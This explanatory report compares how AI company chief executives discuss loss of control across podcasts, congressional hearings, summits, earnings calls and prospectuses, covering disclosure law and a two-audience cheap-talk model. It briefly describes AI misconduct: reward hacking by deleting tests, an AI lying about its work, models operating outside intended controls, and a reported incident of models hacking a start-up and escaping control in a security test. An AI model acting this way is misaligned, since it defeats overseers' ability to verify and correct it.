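# How AI executives' loss-of-control talk differs across podcasts, hearings and investor settings

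## The leaders, the settings and how their statements are compared

The chief executives of the companies that build the most capable AI systems often speak publicly about the possibility that people will lose control of those systems. What they say differs between podcasts, legislative hearings, conferences and investor documents. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one example. At a Washington conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, which said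 that advanced AI without enough safeguards can "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes almost all of that sentence, which contains no percentage.

The interview and the prospectus differ in date, author and what prompted them, as well as in audience. Amodei may be frank with an interviewer and guarded with investors, but the other differences could also explain the contrast, and the prospectus is more specific on some points.

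For years, remarks like these reached a fairly small audience. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the signatories by company. The subject drew wider attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post got over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and left lawmakers and investors wondering why the people building AI continue.

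### Loss of control, misalignment and their neighbors

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but it does not always do so, because operators who notice a misaligned system and switch it off have kept control.

Loss of control is different from misuse, in which a person does harm with a system that works as designed, for instance by getting its help with a pathogen. It is also different from job loss, which can happen without a malfunction or any intent to harm, because an AI does the work more cheaply.

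Executives often shift from loss of control to one of these other risks. In December 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked Altman what happens if the tool "decides to take over". Altman replied that society already copes with institutions more capable than any one person, and will continue to as long as there is a reasonably level playing field between people and between companies. His reply addressed the risk of people holding too much power, but the question was about AI taking over. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who collected this exchange and many others, points out that Altman's September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, names only one risk, changes to employment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in a 2024 podcast interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said he worries more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" and put deception by AI systems among "longer-term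 theoretical risks".

Editors can also shift the meaning of "loss of control". When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Sundar Pichai of Google in April 2023 about the downsides of AI, he answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The correspondent then told viewers in a voice-over that this meant control over disinformation and fake images.

Percentages do not separate loss of control from other AI risks. On a podcast in October 2023, in a passage Lovely reproduces, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. He said this included a fault in the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI triggers among them, and a society that cannot handle the change. Readers cannot derive a probability of loss of control from this combined figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk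 factors include human extinction*, gives the same range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower outcome than the one he described on the podcast.

### The speakers and where they appear

Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and heads what is now Google DeepMind, under Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet. Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX now owns his AI company, xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, and Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook. The table gives one or two examples of where each has appeared.

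| Speaker | Podcasts and interviews | Legislators | Summits and launches | Earnings calls | Prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Fox News, 2024 | Senate, 2023 and 2025 | DealBook Summit, 2024 | None (private company) | In preparation, September 2026 |
| Amodei | Bloomberg, 2026 | Senate, 2023 | Axios summit, 2025; Davos, 2026 | None before the November 2026 listing | Anthropic, 2026 |
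| Hassabis | Dwarkesh Podcast, 2024 | – | Davos, 2026 | Pichai speaks for the group | – |
| Musk | Joe Rogan, 2025 | Closed Senate forum, 2023 | Saudi summit, 2024; Grok 4 launch, 2025 | Tesla, quarterly | SpaceX, 2026 |
| Pichai | Lex Fridman, 2025 | Closed Senate forum, 2023 | Paris AI summit, 2025 | Quarterly | Google, 2004 |
| Nadella | WIRED, 2023 | Closed Senate forum, 2023 | Microsoft Build keynotes | Quarterly | Microsoft, 1986 |
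| Zuckerberg | Dwarkesh Podcast, 2024 | Closed Senate forum, 2023 | Meta Connect keynotes | Quarterly | Facebook, 2012 |

The gaps limit what anyone can conclude. Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg hold earnings calls, which are a listed company's quarterly calls with financial analysts. Altman and Amodei, who have said some of the starkest things about AI, ran private companies for nearly the whole period and held none, so nobody can compare what Amodei told a podcast with what he told analysts in the same month. Amodei is about to start holding these calls. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, five months after SpaceX, in a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

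Google, Microsoft and Facebook went public before their executives had frontier AI to discuss, so their prospectuses don't cover it. The nearest equivalent is the list of risks in each company's annual report. The Senate forum of September 2023 took place behind closed doors, and the public has no official transcript. According to press accounts, Musk told senators there that the chance of AI killing everyone is "above zero".

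### What each setting allows

On a podcast or in a long broadcast interview, the host can ask anything and follow up. The guest may have rehearsed but has no script, and an answer can run for several minutes. Emily Chang's 70-minute Bloomberg interview with Amodei, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), ranged from his childhood in San Francisco to military targeting. Audiences for such interviews vary a lot. In one of Amodei's conversations on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host remarked that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward, has no publicly known scaling law, and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. That question was for people who work in the field. An essay has no host. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei set out the risks of powerful AI at the length and in the order he chose.

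A congressional hearing is much more constrained. The witness submits a written statement, which staff and lawyers usually help draft, and reads a short version aloud. Each legislator then gets about five minutes for questions and answers combined, so a long answer uses up the legislator's time. Witnesses can be prosecuted for false testimony. They are speaking both to the legislators and to people watching the broadcast.

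At a summit, the executive gives a prepared speech or sits on a moderated panel before ministers, investors, other executives and the press. Panel answers tend to last a minute or two. The total audience can be much larger than the one in the hall. A joint session with Amodei and Hassabis at Davos in January 2026 drew many online viewers, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), and Gee (2026) published a transcript. A product launch usually has no outside questioner because the company runs the event and writes the script.

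Earnings calls open with remarks that the executives, their investor-relations staff and their lawyers have prepared. Financial analysts then ask a question or two each, mostly about revenue, costs and spending, and the call takes about an hour. Shareholders and traders listen, and some trade on what they hear before the call ends.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, question a prospectus through written comments on drafts rather than aloud, and the company's lawyers do much of the writing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists lawyers from two outside firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, beside Anthropic's own. Cooley and Wachtell are the firms for OpenAI's documents, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Length is not a constraint. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors, the part of a filing that lists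 what could harm an investment, in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported a word count of 69,800, more than four times Meta's at its own listing. The readers are prospective investors and, if the shares later fall, the lawyers who sue on their behalf.

### The four questions

Four questions make statements from such different places comparable:

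1. Does the statement name AI acting against human intentions?
2. Does it give a likelihood?
3. Does it apply to the speaker's own models?
4. Did it come unprompted?

In this report, a candid statement is one that is specific on these points, whether or not it is sincere. An executive can give a precise number for effect or make a vague statement honestly.

Amodei's answer of September 2025 meets one of the four criteria, because it gives a likelihood, 25%. It does not name AI acting against anyone's intentions, since "things" going badly could as easily mean a war or an engineered plague. It is about the future of AI in general, not Claude, and Amodei gave it because an interviewer asked.

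The answers are different for the prospectus sentence. It lists misuse, replication, weaponization, and letting AI systems operate "with a high degree of autonomy" as things that would make the danger worse. Two of those are things people do with AI. Autonomy is closer to loss of control but doesn't quite name it, so the answer to the first question is at most a partial yes. The sentence gives no likelihood, and it refers to "advanced AI systems" in general, not just Anthropic's. On the fourth question, no interviewer prompted the statement. Anthropic had to include the section because securities law requires a company to list its material risks, but the company and its lawyers chose the sentence.

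The result also depends on which sentence one picks. Elsewhere in the same filing, in a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behavior by the models it uses internally could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls". That statement gets a yes on the first and third questions, where Amodei's 25% gets a no. Readers of the whole document have come away with opposite impressions. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a commentator who follows the company, found that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The two were probably applying different standards, since the filing is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses but mild compared with what Anthropic's staff say in public.

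### Date, speaker and question

Amodei's answers about the odds have varied even when the setting was roughly the same. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an interviewer in July 2023 there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that things go wrong. On the October podcast he said 10 to 25%. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he gave no number, saying "I never liked those words" and moving on to the economic benefits. By September 2025 he was giving a figure again, and according to the summary published with Chang's June 2026 interview, he reaffirmed 10 to 25%, this time for "civilizational collapse". Neither the 2024 interview nor the prospectus gives a number, so comparing only those two would suggest that the setting makes no difference. Lovely, writing before the later answers, interpreted the refusal as part of a shift to a more optimistic tone as the company grew,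 but Anthropic has since grown much larger and Amodei has gone back to giving percentages.

The interviewer's question matters at least as much as the setting. In February 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Nadella about AI going wrong in a way that is "lights out for humanity", and he said of runaway AI, "if it happens, it's a real problem". Four months later WIRED asked him whether superintelligence would arrive, and he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Both were press interviews, but CBS asked about catastrophe and WIRED asked about progress.

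Different leaders also appear in different settings. Amodei gives podcast interviews and Zuckerberg holds earnings calls, and the two disagree about the danger in any setting. If podcasts contain more talk of catastrophe than earnings calls, that disagreement is part of the reason, and averages across settings cannot separate it from any effect of the setting itself. A better comparison takes one person in two settings, close together in time, on much the same question, but such pairs are scarce.

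Altman's 2023 statements allow one comparison across settings. In a question-and-answer session that January, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, under oath before senators, he faced a similar question and did not mention extinction, according to Lovely. The hearing may not explain the difference, because in an interview that autumn he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct".

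Pichai's statements in 2025 are another example. At the Paris AI summit in February, he said the biggest risk "could be missing out". On Lex Fridman's podcast later that year, he said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The contrast is sharp, but he was giving a speech in Paris and answering questions on the podcast, so what prompted his remarks changed along with the setting.

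## Why the same person might speak differently to different audiences

Pichai may have sounded more worried on Fridman's podcast than in Paris because ministers were listening at the summit, because nobody there had asked him about extinction, because his staff had cleared the speech, or because his opinion changed in the months between. Critics of the industry would add that warnings about AI can be good for business. Each explanation predicts a different pattern across settings, and more than one can apply to the same person.

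### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that executives tailor what they say to what each audience wants, or to what it might do with the information. If so, an executive who gets the same question from investors and legislators in the same month should give them different answers, and the difference should favor the company. At least one account, in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, describes an executive thinking along these lines. When Zuckerberg first met Musk, in 2014, he tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings about AI because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 essay in Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, retells the story. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would pick up things Musk had said to other people. Because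 senators can also watch podcasts, this kind of overlap limits how far anyone can tailor their statements.

Another possibility is that executives hold one view and reveal only as much of it as they are asked about. If so, the same person should answer a plain question about extinction in much the same way on a podcast, in a hearing and on an earnings call. The settings would differ only because hosts ask about doom and analysts ask about revenue. Nadella's two press interviews in 2023 fit this explanation well, but answers from Tim Cook of Apple and from Altman do not. When *Good Morning America* asked Cook about AI and extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question, as Lovely notes in Obsolete. When Fox News asked Altman about AI taking over, he talked instead about people with too much power.

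Vetting by lawyers may also explain the differences. If it does, an executive's caution should depend on how much of a statement is scripted and how serious a mistake would be, and little on the audience. Earnings calls are a fairly good test, because the same analysts hear prepared remarks and unscripted answers within an hour. If an executive discusses loss of control only in the answers, the audience can't be the reason, although the analysts' questions could be.

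The marketing explanation has two versions. In one, executives use warnings as advertising, because a dangerous product sounds powerful, so warnings should be most common when customers, recruits and investors are listening. In the other, executives use warnings to seek favorable regulation. They should then give most of their warnings to legislators and ask for rules that their own companies can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot.

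Finally, executives may be unsure how large the risk is. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so a sincere person might say 10% one year and 25% another. If so, answers should vary about as much within one kind of setting as between settings, and they should change with developments in AI, not with the dates of share sales. Amodei's interview answers, which went from a range to no number and back to a range, are consistent with this. Lovely also allows that some leaders changed their views as they watched the technology develop. But doubt about the right number doesn't explain why a leader would give percentages to interviewers year after year and never to investors.

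### Whether risk talk is marketing

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. It makes their products sound sophisticated, helps them recruit and encourages investment. It also lets executives influence regulation by presenting themselves as the only people able to help and by encouraging burdensome rules that lock in the advantages of large companies. Rules aimed at hypothetical future systems may also leave today's products alone, and talk about extinction takes time away from discussing copyright and surveillance. These benefits don't depend on whether the danger is real or whether the executives believe in it.

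Lovely's main reply is that most of the people who should profit from this talk avoid it. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of a large one who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. The others mostly dismissed the idea or ignored it:

- Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, said "more hysterical".
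- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Andy Jassy, its chief executive, praised generative AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

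If fear of AI helped sell chips, Huang would have a reason to spread it. Lovely found no public statement on the subject from the head of TSMC, which makes almost all advanced chips. Pichai was already a partial exception at that time, and his 2025 remark to Fridman makes him more of one.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company that sells chips or advertising may gain nothing from alarm while a young AI developer gains a lot. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Lovely's essay, citing a paper on open-source AI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source models, while OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and both positions suited Microsoft.

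The timing of Altman's warnings also counts against the advertising theory. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, and talked about extinction less as the company grew. Someone using fear to raise money would more likely have done the opposite. The warnings also don't look like a bid for favorable regulation, since Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Anthropic is not on that list. In Obsolete, Lovely quotes a message from an anonymous employee at a leading AI company, who told him that the founders' worry is "usually" genuine in private. Outsiders can't check that, and the employee had an interest in the answer.

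*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that the warnings have increased hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, and it found no evidence that the worry caused the investment. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Still, critics would need to show more than that warnings and funding rose together.

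The dispute came back in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led some people to suspect a publicity stunt ahead of the company's share sale. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), an article on a trade site, concedes that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic" but rejects the stunt theory. The day after the resignation, Anthropic's head of alignment research said in public that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. No bank selling shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion wants its client's head of alignment research to say that weeks before the sale.

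Little evidence suggests that executives don't believe their own warnings. It is much easier to defend the claim that warnings have helped some companies, Anthropic in particular, and even State of AI accepts it. A sincere warning can also be good marketing, so proof that a company benefited from a warning doesn't settle whether people should believe it.

### Farrell and Gibbons on speaking to two audiences

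Game theorists often study when listeners should believe a speaker who has something to gain. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows how the answer changes when a second audience is listening. Cheap talk is a message that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. An executive's opinion about losing control of AI, given on a podcast, comes close to this definition.

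In the model, a speaker knows which of two states the world is in, and two audiences do not. The states could be a serious or a slight risk of losing control of AI, and the audiences could be policymakers and investors. Each audience has two possible actions and would take a different one in each state if it knew the truth. Policymakers might regulate or hold off, and investors might sell or buy. The speaker cares what both audiences do.

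The risk is either serious or slight, and four numbers describe how much the speaker gains when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. For policymakers, the gain is v1 if the risk is serious and v2 if it is slight. For investors, the corresponding gains are w1 and w2. A negative number means the speaker would prefer the audience to be wrong in that case.

When speaking privately with policymakers, the speaker gains v1 from telling the truth rather than lying in the first state, and v2 in the second. The truth is credible if v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0, because the speaker then has no reason to lie in either state. In private with investors, the corresponding gains are w1 and w2, and the truth is credible if w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the speaker adds the gains together, and the truth is credible if v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

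Suppose that v = (3, 1) and w = (−4, 2). The company then benefits when policymakers know the truth, perhaps because rules would also bind its reckless competitors, but loses heavily if investors learn that the risk is serious. In private, policymakers can believe what the company tells them, but investors can't, because it would tell them the risk is slight even if it were serious. In public, admitting a serious risk brings the company 3 − 4 = −1, and calling it slight brings 0. The company would therefore always say "slight" in public, and policymakers would learn nothing from its statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this loss of credibility in public "subversion".

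If investors react less strongly, so that w1 = −2, admitting a serious risk in public brings 3 − 2 = 1, which beats lying. Telling the truth about a slight risk brings 1 + 2 = 3, so the public statement becomes credible. Investors still couldn't trust a private assurance, but they can trust the public one because policymakers hear it too. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. With v1 at 3, the threshold for credibility is w1 = −3.

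| Speaker's gain from telling the truth (serious, slight) | w1 = −4 | w1 = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private, policymakers | 3, 1: credible | 3, 1: credible |
| Private, investors | −4, 2: not credible | −2, 2: not credible |
| Public | −1, 3: not credible | 1, 3: credible |

The marketing theory also fits this model. Suppose a company gains with investors by sounding dangerous whatever the truth, with w = (3, −1), and gains with policymakers by sounding harmless whatever the truth, with v = (−1, 3). Neither audience should believe what it says in private, but both can believe what it says in public, where the sums are 2 and 2. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and a union to think it is poor. A company that profits from alarm may therefore still be worth believing in public, as long as another audience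 punishes alarm. If warnings win favorable regulation as well as investment, the company gains with both audiences by sounding dangerous whatever the truth, so its warnings carry no information.

Silence can also be the best choice. With v still (3, 1) and w still (−2, 2), suppose that without any statement policymakers act as if the risk were serious and investors act as if it were slight. If the risk is serious, the speaker gets 3 from silence and 1 from a credible public statement of the truth. If it is slight, the speaker gets 2 from silence and 3 from the truth. A speaker who had to commit to one or the other before learning which was the case would prefer silence whenever the chance of a serious risk was above one in three. An executive whose regulators are already worried and whose shareholders are calm is in roughly this position.

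Experiments give the basic idea some support. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports clear laboratory evidence that adding an audience changed communication between the sender and the original receiver. Farrell and Gibbons's exact results are more fragile. In their two-state model, a speaker who is credible to each audience in private is always credible in public. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) gives the speaker three possible types and finds cases where the speaker can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. Risk from AI has many more than two levels, so the two-state result may not hold for it. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which matters to executives because their old interviews are easy to find, and nobody outside a company can measure v and w.

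The model's other assumption, that talk has no direct consequences for the speaker, holds for podcasts but not prospectuses. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a similar exception, in which a firm that reports higher profits to impress the stock market also raises its own tax bill, so its report is not cheap talk. Penalties for what a company tells Congress or investors also keep its statements from being cheap talk, and those penalties differ a lot between settings.

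### What the law punishes in each setting

A witness who knowingly lies to Congress about something material commits a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the 1996 text on govinfo. For statements to Congress, apart from administrative matters such as procurement, the section applies only to an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or other congressional body. Congress set that limit in 1996, a year after a Supreme Court decision narrowed the statute. The same law restored prosecutors' power over false statements to the legislative and judicial branches, according to the Justice Department. Witnesses who testify under oath are also subject to the perjury laws, according to the Congressional Research Service.

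These laws do little to make testimony complete. The statute punishes concealment by a "trick, scheme, or device", but a witness who isn't asked about extinction can leave it out without breaking the law. To convict an executive over a forecast, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive didn't believe it.

In a prospectus, a company must disclose bad news without being asked. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of filings, requires "a discussion of the material factors" that make an investment "speculative or risky", as reprinted by the National Law Review. The company must also explain how each risk affects it or its securities, and if the discussion exceeds 15 pages, it must add a summary of no more than two pages, according to the text on FindLaw. The rule concerns losses to investors, so a company has to present even human extinction as something that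 affects its business. State of AI expected Anthropic to describe the danger in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, but the company also named "existential risks to humanity" directly.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defense. Damages can't exceed the public offering price, which caps them at $81.3 billion in Anthropic's case.

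It is harder to judge whether a remote catastrophe is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court assessed the materiality of an uncertain event by weighing its probability against its magnitude. By that test, even a small chance of losing everything can be material to investors, and the probabilities Amodei has given publicly are not small.

A safe harbor generally protects listed companies from private lawsuits over ordinary forecasts that turn out wrong, if the company labeled them as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements". Congress added this protection to both of the main securities statutes through the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (SEC 1996). This is why earnings calls open with a disclaimer that refers listeners to the risk factors. The safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so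 a company selling shares for the first time has less protection for optimistic forecasts than a company like Microsoft has every quarter, and more reason to include warnings.

The quiet period restricts what a company can say outside the prospectus. Before a company files its registration statement, it may not offer the shares to the public, and the SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. Between filing and the SEC's approval, the company can make oral offers, but written offers generally have to be in a prospectus that meets the legal requirements. Some restrictions continue for a few weeks after trading starts. Companies may publish a short notice under Rule 135. Anthropic (2026) did so on June 1, announcing that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The notice did not mention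 the business or its risks.

The rules don't forbid executives to discuss the dangers of AI. Bloomberg published Amodei's long interview, including his 10 to 25% estimate, in the same month as that notice. But an interview can become a legal problem. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's share sale, so Google reproduced it in its prospectus. Lawyers who remember that case will advise silence, so a company's failure to answer a controversy during these months is poor evidence about what its leaders think. The restrictions may loosen, since an SEC proposal would extend the more flexible communication rules of large, established issuers to many more companies, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements*.

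Regulation FD (fair disclosure) applies once a company is listed. If an executive gives material nonpublic information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must also publish it, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was unintentional. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to legislators and officials. In the two-audience model, Regulation FD largely closes the private channel to investors but leaves open the private channel to policymakers, which is the only credible channel when w1 = −4.

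Together, these rules should lead companies to err towards listing dangers in a prospectus, because leaving out a risk that later materializes can cost billions, while adding a paragraph costs almost nothing. In a February 2026 speech, SEC chair Paul Atkins complained that companies catalogue "nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation", according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026). Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* reports that he also asked whether risk factors are there to convey what keeps managers up at night or to build a legal defense. Even when Item 105 prohibited generic risks outright, fear of lawsuits pushed companies towards long lists, the National Law Review reported.

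A prospectus from an AI developer will therefore probably name AI acting against human intentions as a risk and apply it to the company's own models, since investors are buying a stake in those models. It probably won't give a likelihood, because Item 105 doesn't require one and a figure would give plaintiffs something to attack. Lawyers would want loss of control listed even if the chief executive thought it very unlikely, so its presence is weak evidence of what the chief executive believes, though its absence would be much more surprising.

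## What leaders say in podcasts and long interviews

The best-known estimates by AI executives of the probability of catastrophe, Amodei's and Musk's, both come from interviews. Podcast hosts have good reasons to ask for a number, since it is easy to remember and makes a good headline, while lawyers have good reasons to keep such numbers out of a prospectus.

### Where the percentages came from

Amodei's range of 10 to 25% dates from 2023. When a podcast host asked for his p(doom) that October, his answer began, in Lovely's transcription, "I think I've often said", so he had probably used the figure before. He declined to give a number in November 2024, and the interviewer joked that Amodei had learned his lesson. At the Axios conference in September 2025, he gave 25%. That is the top of his old range, so he may have become more worried or may just have left out the lower end.

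The range covers several kinds of catastrophe, and Amodei did not say how much of it comes from a fault in the model itself. He did give a full breakdown of a different estimate in *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 episode of Patel's technically detailed podcast. He was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He split the remaining 10% about evenly between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel.

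In October 2024, Musk told an investment summit in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". He may have given that range before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, points out that he was raising billions for xAI at the time.

Four months later Musk gave a different version to Joe Rogan, a comedian with a very large podcast audience. Rogan had asked whether AI could help with engineering problems such as heat shields. Musk said it could, put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, and added "Only 20% chance of annihilation", according to Sportskeeda. The bad outcome was now annihilation. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a bad outcome that humanity could survive, yet Musk went on to describe one, an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone. The 20% looks more like a way of saying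 that the danger is real but unlikely than an estimate he had worked out.

A few weeks later, Rogan told another guest, the comedian Andrew Schulz, that even a 20% chance made him nervous. Sportskeeda's account of the episode describes the 20% as the chance that AI "could pose a dangerous problem", which is much milder than annihilation.

### Musk on whether humans stay in control

Musk gave much fuller answers in February 2026, when Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him. The chapter on alignment and Grok, xAI's chatbot, lasted 23 minutes. Musk has argued that a colony on Mars would let civilization survive a disaster on Earth, so Patel asked why a dangerous AI wouldn't follow people there. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about, and that the important thing was for consciousness to spread. When Patel asked whether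 humans would still control the AIs, Musk said that was hard to imagine if humans had only 1% of all intelligence. Later he said that if AI had a million times as much intelligence as people, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control".

Few executives have said this so directly, but the statement scores only moderately well on the four questions. Musk said that people would lose control, but not that AI would act against their wishes, since he hopes it will have good values. He gave no likelihood. He expressed doubt about his own models too, saying he couldn't be sure that Grok would do everything he hoped. It was Patel who raised the subject.

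Patel kept pressing Musk on his plan to make Grok seek the truth. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe will want to see what becomes of humanity, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving those governments, so an AI could be truthful about physics without being safe. He added that an AI might find something else more interesting than people. Musk answered that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying.

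Musk then raised a danger himself, saying that an AI could "go insane and do terrible things" if developers make it "politically correct", which he defined as making it say things it doesn't believe. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith's nature secret from them, so it concludes it must deliver them dead.

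Patel replied that most training has little to do with politics. Developers reward a model for solving problems, and the model can earn the reward by cheating, such as by deleting the test its code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Patel expected people to catch less of it as models got smarter. "Reality is the best verifier," Musk said, meaning that a design either works or fails. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk replied that humans fool each other all the time.

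Musk described xAI's technical approach only when Patel asked for it. He wants debugging tools that trace a mistake, or an attempt at deception, to its origin inside the model, and he credited Anthropic with good work on this. Patel then asked what he was waiting to see before expanding that research a hundredfold. Musk began to say that xAI had several hundred people, broke off to explain why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher", and never answered the question.

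In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed Musk for 90 minutes at a Tesla factory in Texas. It was his first long interview since SpaceX listed its shares the month before, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. She asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He thought humans were unlikely to be in control by then, and said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of something far more intelligent.

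Minton Beddoes also reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and asked whether he had changed his view. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a partial transcript, records his reply as "It's not zero." He said he had decided to look on the bright side, and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one. When she asked again whether the figure was still 10 to 20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

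Musk gave Rogan, a friendly host, a percentage unprompted, but avoided giving one to a journalist who asked twice. The SpaceX listing may partly explain the difference, since he had new shareholders to think about, but he was already running a listed company, Tesla, when he talked to Rogan. The Economist observed that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests", because his companies make the AI and the robots. He could also have changed his mind. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that the interview took place the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, so his advice to "enjoy the ride" was not a comment on that incident.

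### Amodei on doomers, misaligned AI and Claude

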